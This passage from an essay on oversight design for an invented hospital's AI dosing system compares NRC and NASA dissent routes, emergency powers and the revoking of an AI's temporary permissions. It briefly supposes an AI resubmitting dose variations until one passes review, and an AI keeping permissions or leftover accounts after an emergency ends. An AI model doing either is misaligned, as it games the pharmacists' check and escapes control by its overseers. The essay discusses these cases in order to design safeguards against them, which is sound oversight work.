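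Aldrich and the launch director both testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection, as did the head of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's associate administrator for space flight. The launch director said he wouldn't have launched if he had known. That is easy to say in hindsight, but he should have had the chance to make the decision knowing about the objection.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case as an example of misconduct but changed her mind. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes checking three of the most controversial rule violations that the commission had alleged and finding that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the launch was a mistake by people doing what their organisation considered normal, and she called the underlying process "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster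 Became a Case Study* explains that NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back despite it.

The two accounts point to different remedies. If managers gave in to a customer or a schedule, the reviewer needs protection from such pressure. If Vaughan is right, protection and discipline would have helped less, because the rules let Mulloy settle the question. On either account, it would have helped to require that any recommendation against launching go to the top of the chain, even if its author later withdrew it.

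The hospital should write down who has to prove what. As in a disagreement between two reviewers, the pharmacist only has to raise something that people can check, and doesn't have to show that 575 mg of carboplatin would harm the patient. The oncologist then has to show that the dose is right for the patient.

### How the NRC and NASA handle dissent

Dissent is recorded disagreement from someone entitled to be heard on a decision. A reviewer at a gate can stop a proposal, but a dissenter can usually only make the people in charge listen. The hospital needs a route for dissent as well as a gate, because a nurse may think the sorting rule is unsafe, or a pharmacist may object to a new version of the AI system.

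The NRC has two such routes. "Non-concurrence" is for documents that are still circulating for approval inside the agency. The directive by the NRC (2020) sets out these steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with the people responsible for the document.
2. If that fails, she submits a form, normally within five business days of announcing that she will, with her reasons and preferably an alternative.
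3. A programme manager checks that she is eligible and may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly. Her supervisor reads the form and can add comments.
4. An approver, normally the senior manager above the person who will sign the document, names a coordinator. The coordinator agrees a summary of the dispute with her and evaluates it.
5. The form goes to everyone who has to agree to the document, and those who have already agreed may change their minds.
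6. The approver signs the form, and only then does the document go out. In rare cases the signer can go ahead sooner, after consulting the head of the NRC's enforcement office.

When an employee opposes a document, managers are not allowed to blame her for the delay or take her off the document to keep her from dissenting. But she gets written reasons only if she asks for them, and the approver is in the same line of management as the document's owner.

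The other route, the "differing professional opinion", lets an employee challenge a position the agency has already adopted. According to the NRC (2023), a panel of knowledgeable employees reviews the objection, then an office director or regional administrator makes and explains the decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to its commissioners. The agency aimed to reach a decision within 135 business days and resolve an appeal within 77, about ten months altogether.

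In March 2026 the NRC revised both routes. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15, while differing professional opinions should take 11 to 21. The staff assigned to a case will work only on that case until it is finished, and a screening tool will rank each case by its importance to safety. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, which shows that the NRC can meet the timetable but doesn't show whether its answers were good.

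Congress had told the NRC to keep any delay in proportion to a dissent's importance for safety, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended much the same. Quick answers help dissenters too, because an answer after ten months may come too late to matter. But ranking dissents by importance is risky, because people often disagree about how important a problem is, as Mulloy and Boisjoly did.

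The NRC had a dispute of this kind when its staff proposed new criteria for deciding whether an inspector's finding is more than minor, and someone filed a non-concurrence. The staff reported the objection in their paper to the commissioners, who approved the criteria anyway, as NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records. Unlike Aldrich, the commissioners knew about the objection when they decided.

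NASA's process for handling dissent, originally called "dissenting opinion", has been called Formal Dissent since 2020. Under the older guidance in *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a dissenter must have a sound rationale, think the issue important enough for higher management, and ask NASA to record and resolve it. Merely preferring another option isn't enough. According to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), the engineering, safety and medical authorities guide the dissent upwards, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator. NASA's project rules say that managers should resolve a dispute with one of these authorities before acting whenever possible. A manager may go ahead at risk in the meantime, but must tell the next level up.

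| Route | Who decides | By when | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Normally the senior manager above the signer | Target of 11–15 business days | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| NRC differing professional opinion | An office director or regional administrator, after a panel's review | Target of 11–21 business days | The position is already in force; officials can act sooner on an urgent danger |
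| NASA Formal Dissent | The next level of management, and so on up to the administrator | "Timely", with no set number of days | Preferably, but a manager may proceed at risk |

None of these routes can settle a dispute with an organization's top leaders. *Flying* reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim administrator a formal dissent about "rapid and wasteful changes". They objected to policies dictated by the White House, which had appointed him.

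*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public cases in which a dissent channel had changed a policy. Some successes may not be publicly visible. For example, if an employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission objects to a document and then accepts a revised version, the official copy doesn't show that she objected, although the agency keeps the form she filed.

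For the hospital, 11 business days is far too long to argue about one dose but reasonable for a dispute about a rule. The hospital can also hold back only the work in dispute. Suppose a pharmacist says that the sorting rule doesn't account for a new antibiotic that harms the kidneys, and six of the 81 doses that the rule passes each day are for patients taking it. Until someone answers her, those six go to full review, which takes 36 minutes a day, and the other 75 go ahead as usual.

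### Whether people speak up

In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and ordered 20 mg of a drug whose label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg. Twenty-one were about to give it when an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried something similar in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues as usual. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

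The experiments differed in several ways, so they can't show which change made nurses refuse. But letting a pharmacist consult a colleague takes little effort, and a pharmacist working alone at night should have a number to call.

Airlines began training crews to speak up after a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978, killing ten people. The captain had been preoccupied with a landing-gear problem, and his crew hadn't pressed him hard enough about the fuel. The training, called crew resource management, teaches junior crew to state concerns plainly and captains to listen. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of it in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the studies couldn't establish whether it made flying safer, because accidents are too rare for an easy comparison.

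Training clinicians to speak up has had mixed results in hospital simulations. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught 40 trainee anaesthetists how to challenge a senior colleague, and they did it better in a second simulation than in the first. Practice alone might explain the improvement. Daniel Raemer and colleagues ran a stronger test in 2016, with 71 experienced anaesthetists and random assignment. Those who had the training before a simulated operation were not significantly more likely to speak up than those who hadn't.

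The hospital therefore shouldn't depend on training to make people brave. A pharmacist who can stop a dose with one click needs less courage than one who has to interrupt a consultant. The nurse who gives the drug should also have a button to put it on hold. In meetings about the sorting rule, the chair should ask each person by name for a yes or a no, starting with the most junior, and shouldn't count silence as agreement.

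### Protection from retaliation

The NRC revised both of its procedures partly in response to staff surveys and a 2018 study of reprisal and its "chilling effect". It forbids reprisal and tracks how many employees allege it. But Nuclear News reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, so the number of allegations will be tiny even if reprisal is common. An anonymous survey of people who considered dissenting but decided against it would reveal more. Boeing's internal survey covered roughly the right subject, fear of reporting undue pressure.

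New laws on AI protect only some of the people who might raise concerns. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees of companies that develop the most advanced models, but only if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

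None of this would help the hospital's pharmacist, because she doesn't work for an AI developer and a faulty dosing system harms patients one at a time. An older California law, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, protects hospital staff who complain about unsafe care, whatever the cause. If the hospital punishes someone within 120 days of a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital, which holds the records, can show otherwise.

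Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Act's duties on human oversight don't apply yet, so a pharmacist who reported a useless approval gate today might not be reporting a breach of the Act.

A court can compensate a pharmacist years after she loses her job for dissenting, but the hospital can make retaliation harder from the start. For a year after someone dissents, a person outside their reporting line should have to approve any decision to dismiss them, demote them or give them a worse rota. The hospital should also promise in writing that staff may take safety concerns to its regulator without asking its permission.

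### Overruling and resubmitting

An oncologist whose proposal is rejected might send it to another pharmacist, hoping for a different answer. If either of two pharmacists can release a dose, the chance that a wrong dose gets through rises from 30% to 51% when their misses are independent, and to 48% when they are moderately dependent. A second opinion makes patients safer only if both pharmacists must approve the dose.

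The software should therefore link proposals by patient, drug and treatment round, so that changing 575 mg to 570 mg doesn't count as a new proposal. It should refuse a resubmission that contains no new evidence and no real change. Any other resubmission should go back to the pharmacist who rejected the proposal, unless she supplied the new figure herself. If she is off duty, a colleague should review it, and should see the earlier rejection only after recording her own figure for the patient's filtration rate. An AI system could submit dozens of variations until one was approved, so after two rejections only the oncologist should be able to submit another, in person and with a reason.

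The first pharmacist will sometimes be wrong, so another qualified pharmacist can overrule her in writing. The reasons have to be on file before the pharmacy prepares the dose, and the first pharmacist gets a copy. A note that says only "Discussed with the oncologist" doesn't count as a reason. The pharmacist who overrules also signs the approval, so nobody has to sign for a dose she believes is wrong.

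The objection stays attached to the approval. Marshall's director read a signed recommendation to launch and heard that the concern had been resolved. If Lund's original recommendation had been on the next page, he might have asked more questions.

Managers shouldn't judge pharmacists by how often they reject. With 49 reviews a day shared among eight pharmacists, each does about 557 a quarter. If all eight catch 70% of the errors and wrongly reject 3% of the correct doses, each will reject about 34 on average, but by chance one could easily reject 23 and another 45. A manager who praised the first and warned the second would be rewarding luck, and the second would learn to approve more. A target for more rejections would be just as bad, because pharmacists could meet it by rejecting correct doses. To judge a pharmacist fairly, the hospital has to use cases where it knows the right answer.

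### Whether easy rejection invites obstruction

Oncologists could reasonably fear that reviewers will reject too much. A pharmacist who rejects everything never approves a wrong dose, so if the hospital blames her for errors but not for delays, she may start rejecting orders she should approve. Someone who dislikes the AI system could also use the gate to sabotage it.

The NRC's experience suggests that protected dissent doesn't have to paralyse an organisation. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year and gets about ten or fewer formal objections, even though its rules shield objectors from blame for the delay. The low number might also mean that staff are afraid to object or think objecting is pointless, so it is weak evidence that they would use the process responsibly if they felt entirely safe.

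The hospital can accept quite a few extra rejections of chemotherapy doses. Suppose that making rejection easier raises the pharmacists' catch rate from 70% to 80%, but also raises their false rejection rate from 3% to 6%. Across the 49 daily reviews, they would stop one more wrong dose about every four days and delay about 1.4 more correct doses a day. That is about six delays for each extra error stopped, which is worthwhile when most delays last only a few hours. If the false rejection rate rose to 20%, they would delay about 34 correct doses for each extra error stopped, and some patients would lose their treatment slot for the day.

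The best protection against obstruction is to settle disputes quickly, because making rejection harder would also discourage a pharmacist who has found a real error. A second qualified pharmacist should answer a disputed rejection within two hours, which limits how long one stubborn reviewer can delay treatment. The reason for a rejection also has to concern the dose in question. A pharmacist who thinks the hospital shouldn't use AI for dosing at all can file a dissent against the system and get a written answer, but she can't reject a patient's carboplatin dose for that reason.

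## Emergency authority and how it ends

At two in the morning, a man with acute leukaemia arrives at the invented hospital. His blood has so many white cells that they are starting to block small vessels in his lungs, and the haematologist wants to begin chemotherapy within the hour. The AI system proposes a dose, which goes on hold, and no qualified pharmacist comes on duty until eight.

The specification should grant emergency authority, which is permission to act without the normal approvals when waiting for them would cause harm. Without it, staff will improvise, perhaps by borrowing a pharmacist's password. But a busy oncologist may use this authority for a dose that could wait, and authority switched on for one night may still be on a month later.

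### The parts of an emergency power

A written emergency power needs six parts:

1. Trigger: what has to be true before anyone may use the power.
2. Lowest permitted approver: the least qualified person who may decide to use it.
3. Scope: which rules the power sets aside. All others stay in force.
4. Clock: when the power ends if nobody does anything.
5. Report: whom the user has to tell, and how soon.
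6. Later review: who judges the decision afterwards, and by what standard.

Leaving out one of these parts can make the others less effective. Without a defined scope, for example, the haematologist might think that permission to skip the pharmacist's review also covers the bedside check that the drug is going to the right patient. Several real emergency powers lack one of these parts, and some work without it for reasons that wouldn't apply in a hospital pharmacy.

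### Why nuclear operators may break their licence

An American nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and tell staff what to do when equipment fails. Until 1983 the regulations did not allow plants to depart from them under any conditions. Denton (1982), then the NRC's head of reactor regulation, sent Congress a proposal to change that.

The proposal gives an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. The plant had tanks called accumulators, which used nitrogen gas to push water into the reactor if its pressure fell. To keep the gas out of the core, someone needed to close off the tanks while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure. The technical specifications prohibited this, because nobody had foreseen the need when the NRC licensed the plant.

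Denton's proposal lists other ways in which written procedures can fail. Several pieces of equipment may break at once, so that the instructions for one failure contradict those for another. An accident may take a different course from the one the procedure was written for. A routine test that falls due during an emergency can distract the crew or put equipment they need out of use. Operators were understandably reluctant to break their licence in such cases, and obeying it could make an accident worse.

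The NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish the proposal, and the final rule followed in April 1983. Section 50.54(x) (eCFR) allows a plant to take reasonable action outside its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

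The test concerns what was apparent at the time, so an investigator shouldn't condemn an operator for missing an option that took a committee three weeks to find. The drawback is that people who don't look for a permitted option won't see one. Before it unlocks an emergency release, the hospital's software could reduce this problem by displaying all eight pharmacists' phone numbers and any treatment a pharmacist has approved in advance for this illness.

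The test also rules out much of the likely misuse. The oncologist who wanted to repeat 575 mg of carboplatin couldn't have called it an emergency, because waiting a day was within the rules and protected the patient better.

A plant that uses the power must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most, then send a written report within 60 days. Under Denton's proposal, the NRC would carefully review each use and penalize the plant only if it had acted unreasonably in all the circumstances. By its own account, the proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify or how NRC staff would judge them. That leaves operators less certain than they would like to be in an emergency. But a list of permitted emergencies would have repeated the original mistake, because its writers would have had to foresee every accident.

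Section 50.54(x) sets no time limit, so the permission lasts as long as the two conditions hold. That probably works in a control room where a full crew is watching the plant and the regulator is on the phone. It would work less well for a hospital that declares a staff shortage, because nobody could say at what hour the shortage stopped being an emergency.

A separate provision allows departures for national security, and eCFR's *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* contains a version for plants licensed under the newer Part 53 rules. Congress or the president establishes the emergency, and the action must be immediately needed for objectives that the national command authority designates through the NRC. The provision sets no minimum rank for the approver and no time limit. This power needs a time limit more than the ordinary emergency power does, because an operator can see when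 a pump is working again but not when a national security emergency is over.

### Who may approve a departure

A departure from the licence requires advance approval from at least a licensed senior operator. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had argued for this in comments attached to the 1982 proposal. As he understood it, ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications, so they couldn't judge what they would be giving up.

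A group that reviewed the lessons of Three Mile Island had wanted the most senior plant and NRC staff available to agree first. Denton rejected asking the NRC because there might be no time, and the NRC employee on site might not be qualified to judge the action. Asking for agreement would also shift responsibility for safety from the plant to its regulator, and would in effect amend the licence without following the amendment procedure. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that wants its chief executive to consent to every emergency dose, since she would add delay and take some of the blame without being able to tell whether the dose was right.

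The authority of the plant's own managers caused more confusion. In a serious emergency, a plant puts an emergency director in charge, who may not hold an operator's licence. A security-plan template that the NRC's staff approved in 2004 had the director get approval from a licensed senior operator. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft for public comment, treated this arrangement as optional. On the agency's reading, anyone above the senior operator in the chain of command may approve the departure without holding a licence or getting a licence holder's agreement. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* lists the final version as issued that October.

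This has some merit because the director may know things the control room doesn't, such as how far an evacuation has got, and two people with equal authority can deadlock while a reactor overheats. But Gilinsky's objection to ordinary operators applies at least as strongly to a manager who has never studied the technical specifications. A plant can avoid the problem by adopting the template's stricter procedure, which requires little more than one extra short conversation.

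In 2026, the NRC copied the 1983 test almost word for word into Part 53. The qualification required to approve a departure depends on what can still go wrong at the plant. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the approver must be at least a senior operator or, at plants whose design relies less on people to control an accident, a "generally licensed reactor operator". After a plant has shut down permanently and removed its fuel from the reactor, a certified fuel handler may approve a departure.

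For the leukaemia patient, the hospital should first let any of its eight pharmacists approve the dose from home, with the review file on screen, even without a handover. If none answers within ten minutes, a senior doctor who didn't propose the dose, such as the one in charge of intensive care that night, may release it, but a hospital manager still may not.

### What a pilot may do alone

In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, US regulation 14 CFR 91.3 lets the pilot in command deviate from the general flight rules without anyone's agreement, but only "to the extent required" by the emergency. For airlines, 14 CFR 121.557 extends this authority to the company's procedures and the minimum weather for landing. Under this limit, a pilot with smoke in the cabin may break a speed limit to reach the runway sooner, but the smoke does not justify exceeding her permitted working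 hours the next day.

If an airline dispatcher learns of an emergency first, the dispatcher must tell the pilot, ask for a decision and have it recorded. The dispatcher may act alone only when the pilot can't be reached. Afterwards, the pilot must send a written report within ten days of returning to home base, and a dispatcher who declared the emergency must send one within ten days of the emergency. Under the general rule, which also covers private flights, a pilot has to write a report only if the FAA asks for one.

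This power has no time limit either, but every flight ends within hours, and an airline will almost certainly notice if its aeroplane lands in a different city than planned. Nothing comparable would end a hospital's emergency release or draw attention to it.

People can also fail to use an emergency power when they should. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they were running out of fuel but never declared the emergency that would have given them priority. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 people. An emergency power should therefore have one plain way to invoke it, such as a single button, and reviewers should not punish someone who used it reasonably but turned out to be wrong.

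### Detention, untested treatments and restraint

Emergency powers in medicine have much tighter limits, probably because the patient often can't object. In England and Wales, section 4 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows detention for assessment on one doctor's recommendation, instead of the usual two, when the need is urgent and waiting for the second would cause "undesirable delay". An approved mental health professional or the patient's nearest relative makes the application. The detention lapses 72 hours after admission unless the hospital's managers have received a second recommendation by then.

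The applicant for an emergency detention must have seen the patient within the previous 24 hours, compared with 14 days for an ordinary application, so the law requires more recent evidence when fewer people check it. The second doctor's recommendation converts the emergency detention into an ordinary one rather than renewing it, and the detention must then meet the ordinary requirements, including the rules on assessors' conflicts of interest. As the relevant parts come into force, the Mental Health Act 2025 raises the level of harm that justifies detention and replaces the nearest relative with a person the patient nominates, but it doesn't appear to change the 72-hour limit.

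The FDA has a similar arrangement for treatments it hasn't approved. Research on people normally needs prior approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the participants. Under 21 CFR 56.104, a doctor may use an experimental drug or device without that approval if the patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment is acceptable and there is no time to get the board's approval. The doctor must tell the board within five working days, and the board must review any later use at the same institution in advance.

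Limiting the exception to one use works better here than limiting it to a number of hours, because it stops a hospital from running an unapproved study one emergency at a time. But it can also deny a second patient emergency treatment. The FDA's guidance accepts that it would be wrong to refuse that patient only because the board hasn't had time to meet. This is humane, but the board has to meet quickly after the first case, or more and more patients will be treated without its approval.

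The most detailed time limits are those for restraining or secluding patients in American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. eCFR's *Condition of participation* allows restraint or seclusion only to protect someone's immediate physical safety, and only when milder measures won't work. When the patient is violent or self-destructive, an order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one for a younger child. A doctor, another licensed practitioner or a specially trained nurse must see the patient face to face within an hour of the start. Staff can renew the order for up to 24 hours in total, after which a doctor or other authorised practitioner must examine the patient before writing a new one.

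Staff must also end the restraint as soon as they can, even if the order has time left. Without that duty, they could easily get into the habit of restraining patients for the four-hour maximum. If a patient dies in restraints or within a day of leaving them, the hospital generally has to tell the federal government by the end of the next business day.

The rule forbids standing orders that let staff restrain a patient whenever they see the need. Standing permission is right for leucovorin, however, because a pharmacist can specify the hours and amounts in advance, and giving the drug makes more work for the nurse. With restraint, staff judge on the spot whether a patient is dangerous, and their shift becomes easier once they have restrained him.

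| Emergency power | Lowest permitted approver | When it ends | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from a nuclear licence | Licensed senior operator or someone above | No set time | Within an hour |
| Airline pilot's deviation | The pilot | No set time, but the flight ends | Within ten days of returning to base |
| Detention on one recommendation | One doctor and the applicant | 72 hours after admission | To the hospital's managers, on admission |
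| Emergency use of an unapproved treatment | The treating doctor | After one use | Within five working days |
| Restraint of a violent adult | Doctor or other authorised practitioner | After four hours, or sooner if possible | In the patient's record; deaths to the government |

### Clocks, events and missing confirmations

Ordinary approvals expire too. A dispatcher's authorisation for a US airline flight covers a planned stop, but the FAA's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* require a new one if the aeroplane waits there for more than an hour on a domestic route, or more than six hours on an international or charter flight. A storm can arrive within either limit, so the dispatcher must also pass on any new weather information during the flight.

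An approval can end at a set time, when a particular event occurs, or when somebody fails to confirm it. Each protects against something the others don't.

An approval that expires at a set time ends without anyone having to notice a change, but the facts can change before then. If a hospital's approval for a carboplatin dose lasts eight hours and a new kidney result changes the correct dose after two, a nurse could still give the wrong dose during the remaining six.

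Making an approval expire on an event deals with that case, as long as the event is definite and something detects it. The arrival of a new creatinine result is definite, but the end of a shortage is a matter of judgment, and people who benefit from the emergency will tend to see it as still going on. The old approval also stays in force if the event goes undetected, as when the laboratory's link to the hospital record is down and the software receives no new result.

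Ending a permission when confirmation is missing solves this problem. The permission lasts only as long as a person or system keeps renewing it, so it ends if a link breaks or a person is absent. The detention that lapses without a second doctor's confirmation works this way, as does a train's dead man's pedal, which applies the brakes when the driver stops pressing it.

However, the confirmation has to be something that can't happen by default. In January 2003, a train driver near Waterfall in Australia had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the dead man's pedal down. The train derailed and seven people died. A pharmacist who clicks "continue" on the hour without opening anything is also confirming by default.

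It also matters whether silence ends a permission or a protection. A newly licensed reactor may be limited to 5% power because of faults in the emergency plans for the surrounding area. According to the eCFR, the limit lifts 30 days after the Federal Emergency Management Agency reports that the faults are corrected, unless the NRC objects within that time. Removing a protection through silence may be acceptable when another agency has already checked the corrections, but the NRC's role is then monitoring and no longer an approval gate.

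An ordinary approval at the hospital needs a rule for new data, a time limit and a final check before use. Suppose a pharmacist approves carboplatin at nine, a new kidney result arrives at noon and the nurse is due to give the dose at four. The new result ends the approval at noon, because kidney function is on the list of data the dose depends on. Without a new result, the approval would have expired at midnight. When the nurse scans the bag at four, the software checks the laboratory's system for newer results. If that system doesn't respond, the dose goes on hold until someone phones the laboratory.

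### How long the power should last

Most of these time limits seem to rest on judgement, but the NRC has a method for working one out. Its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) covers plants that are about to break a technical specification but are not in an emergency. For example, if the specification allows 72 hours to repair a pump and the repair will take 80, the plant would have to shut down because of the extra eight hours. NRC staff can agree not to enforce the limit for a stated period if the operator couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem and there is no time to amend the licence. The operator must also take temporary measures, such as stopping other maintenance, so that the risk doesn't rise significantly.

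One of the measures of that risk is:

added risk = (rate of core damage with the equipment out − normal rate) × time

If the normal rate were 1 in 100,000 a year and the rate without the pump were 5 in 100,000 (both invented), eight hours without it would add a risk of about 1 in 27 million, and a month would add about 1 in 300,000. The added risk accumulates over time, so a small increase in danger can become a large one if nobody ends it.

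The hospital can do the same calculation with reviews instead of hours. The 49 doses that get full review each day contain about 2.3 serious errors, and pharmacists catch 70% of them, so about one extra error reaches a patient for every 30 reviews skipped. Skipping reviews from nine to eleven in the morning, when 32 proposals arrive, would let through about one extra error. Skipping them from one to four in the afternoon, when only six arrive, would let through about 0.2. The afternoon bypass is longer but much safer, so a limit set only in hours would control the risk poorly.

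An emergency release should therefore cover one named dose for one patient. For a wider emergency, the hospital should set both a maximum number of doses and a time limit, and the emergency authority should end when either is reached.

Limiting the scope of a suspension can reduce the danger further. If flu keeps five of the eight pharmacists at home, the hospital can first suspend unaided practice and the second reviews of first doses. That saves 70 minutes a day and leaves one full review for every dose that needs it. The hospital could also adapt the NRC's requirement for temporary measures by postponing treatment that can safely wait, so that fewer proposals need review.

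### When renewal becomes routine

A time limit achieves little if renewing the power is easier than letting it end. The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, when four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice that the emergency will continue and sends the notice to Congress. In November 1979, Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran, where militants had taken American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have since renewed the emergency more than 40 times.

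The Act also requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for decades they mostly ignored this requirement. Ending an emergency is also difficult because it takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House of Representatives failed to override the veto.

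Many of the renewals have had broad support, because presidents use declared emergencies as the legal basis for economic sanctions that Congress has often wanted to continue. In those cases the yearly deadline neither protects against abuse nor forces Congress to write a permanent law. A policy that has lasted since 1979 is no longer an emergency measure and should have to be approved through ordinary legislation.

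The expiry is weak because the president, who holds the power, can renew it with a short notice, while anyone who wants to end it has to overcome a veto. The hospital would make the same mistake if the head of the cancer clinic could extend reduced review by clicking a button every four hours.

American restraint orders have a better safeguard, since someone must examine the patient after 24 hours. But the same doctor may write the next order, and the regulation sets no final limit. For patients who aren't violent, hospitals set their own renewal policy. Another option is to make renewals shorter than the first order. After a reactor accident, an NRC order to complete the clean-up lasts at most a year and each renewal at most six months, so once the first order expires, the plant's case is re-examined at least every six months until the work is done.

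Having a different person decide each renewal helps for the same reason that an independent second reviewer does. Suppose the hospital no longer needs its emergency measures, and anyone asked to extend them has a 40% chance of wrongly agreeing. If one person makes three decisions and repeats her first answer each time, the measures have a 40% chance of surviving all three, compared with about 6% if three people decide independently. Colleagues in one hospital won't be fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhere in between.

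The hospital could let the head of pharmacy start the measures for four hours. A senior doctor from outside the cancer clinic could then renew them for two hours, and the medical director could renew them a final time for another two. Before deciding on a renewal, each would have to see how many doses had skipped a check and what problems the pharmacists had since found with those doses. After eight hours, the hospital has to postpone treatment, send patients elsewhere or change its specification by the normal route. A shortage that lasts a month is a staffing problem, and the hospital shouldn't be able to treat it as a series of emergencies.

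### Ending the power safely

Stopping everything the moment emergency authority expires can be dangerous. The NRC regards full operation and complete shutdown as a reactor's two safest states, and says that moving between them may increase the risk. It sometimes declines to enforce a limit so that a plant can make the change in a more orderly way. Stopping a chemotherapy infusion partway through can pose a similar problem.

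Safe unwinding means ending a power without abandoning people in the middle of what it started. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens to each dose when an emergency power ends:

| State of the dose | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Not yet prepared | It goes on hold for a normal review |
| Prepared but not started | It goes on hold, and a pharmacist reviews it before anything else in the queue |
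| Infusion running | The nurse continues, while a pharmacist reviews it at once and can stop it |
| Already given | A pharmacist reviews it the same day, while staff may still be able to treat an overdose |
| Methotrexate given, leucovorin still due | The leucovorin continues on schedule |

For a short time, the hospital relies on monitoring the running infusion. Stopping every infusion automatically would interrupt many correct treatments to catch a few wrong ones, and the pharmacist may need only six minutes.

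An emergency approval can also last past its time limit because the sorting rule carries approvals over to unchanged doses. Suppose the intensive care doctor releases the leukaemia patient's first dose, and the oncologist proposes the same dose for the next round. Unless the software marks the first release as an emergency, the second dose may pass as a repeat of an approved one, without a pharmacist having reviewed either. Until a pharmacist has reviewed the first dose in full, the software should label it "released without review" and the sorting rule should ignore its approval.

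People need time to prepare before emergency authority ends. If nobody has called a second doctor by the seventy-first hour of an emergency detention, the hospital may have to let a very ill patient leave. An alert halfway through the detention, naming the person who must find the second doctor, would leave time to do so. The hospital's software could also warn the head of pharmacy an hour before reduced review ends, so that she can move staff or postpone doses.

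### Withdrawing an AI system's temporary permissions

Normally, the hospital's AI system can only propose doses. During the flu outbreak, the hospital might also let it move appointments and choose which proposals the pharmacists see first. These permissions save staff time, but the order of the queue can affect which patients wait, so the hospital will want to revoke them when the outbreak ends.

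Once an emergency is over, the scheduling software itself has to enforce the limit by rejecting any change that only the emergency permission allowed. Telling the AI system that the emergency has ended isn't enough, because a system built on a language model may still have the old permission in its stored instructions or may misinterpret the new ones.

Software usually proves its permissions with an access token, a piece of data that it sends with each request. Many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, and the receiving program checks only those. This check is fast and works even when the network is partly down. But if an administrator cancels such a token at noon and it expires at midnight, programs that don't consult a central list will keep accepting it for twelve hours, while the administrator's screen shows the permission as withdrawn.

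Short-lived tokens fix most of this. The hospital could issue tokens that last five minutes and have a separate program replace them for as long as the emergency authority is in force. If someone ends the emergency, or if the issuing program crashes, the AI system loses the permission within five minutes. Computer scientists call this arrangement a lease, and Cary Gray and David Cheriton described it in 1989 for computers that share files. Because the permission expires unless it is renewed, a fault in the issuing program could interrupt the system when the hospital most needs it. That risk is tolerable for moving appointments, because a receptionist can move them by hand.

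The AI system must not be able to issue its own tokens, extend them or declare the emergency that justifies them. It may report that the queue is growing and ask for more authority, but that request must go through the same review as any other proposal.

The end of a token doesn't undo what the system has already set in motion. At 11:58 it may have scheduled forty appointment changes for the following night, or passed a task to another program that has permissions of its own. The hospital therefore has to do four things when the emergency ends:

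1. Stop issuing tokens, and cancel any that are still valid.
2. Put every action that the system has scheduled but not completed on hold, and have a person release or delete each one.
3. Find any accounts, copies or tasks that the system created while it had the extra permissions, and close those that the hospital didn't intend to keep.
4. Send a harmless test request, such as moving a fictitious patient's appointment, and confirm that the scheduling software refuses it.

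The test request takes a minute and is the only one of these steps that shows whether the permission is gone. The hospital should also run the test before the next emergency, so that it doesn't discover during an outbreak that it can't revoke the permission.

Permissions that people grant casually should also expire. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" in Claude Code is usually trying to finish one task, and she may never think about that permission again. If the click covered only that task, or that afternoon, she would see a few more prompts each week, but an old permission couldn't let through a command she would now refuse.

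## Testing whether the gate catches errors

The hospital's rules about reviewers, disagreements and emergencies achieve little if its pharmacists still approve wrong doses. Managers will probably look first at the approval rate, because the software can calculate it from the buttons people press. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. One pharmacist catches 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the correct ones. Another rejects 2.4% of proposals at random without opening any files, and so has about the same approval rate, 97.6%.

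| Per 1,000 proposals | Careful pharmacist | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 20 | 14 | about 0.5 |
| Correct proposals rejected, out of 980 | about 10 | about 23.5 |
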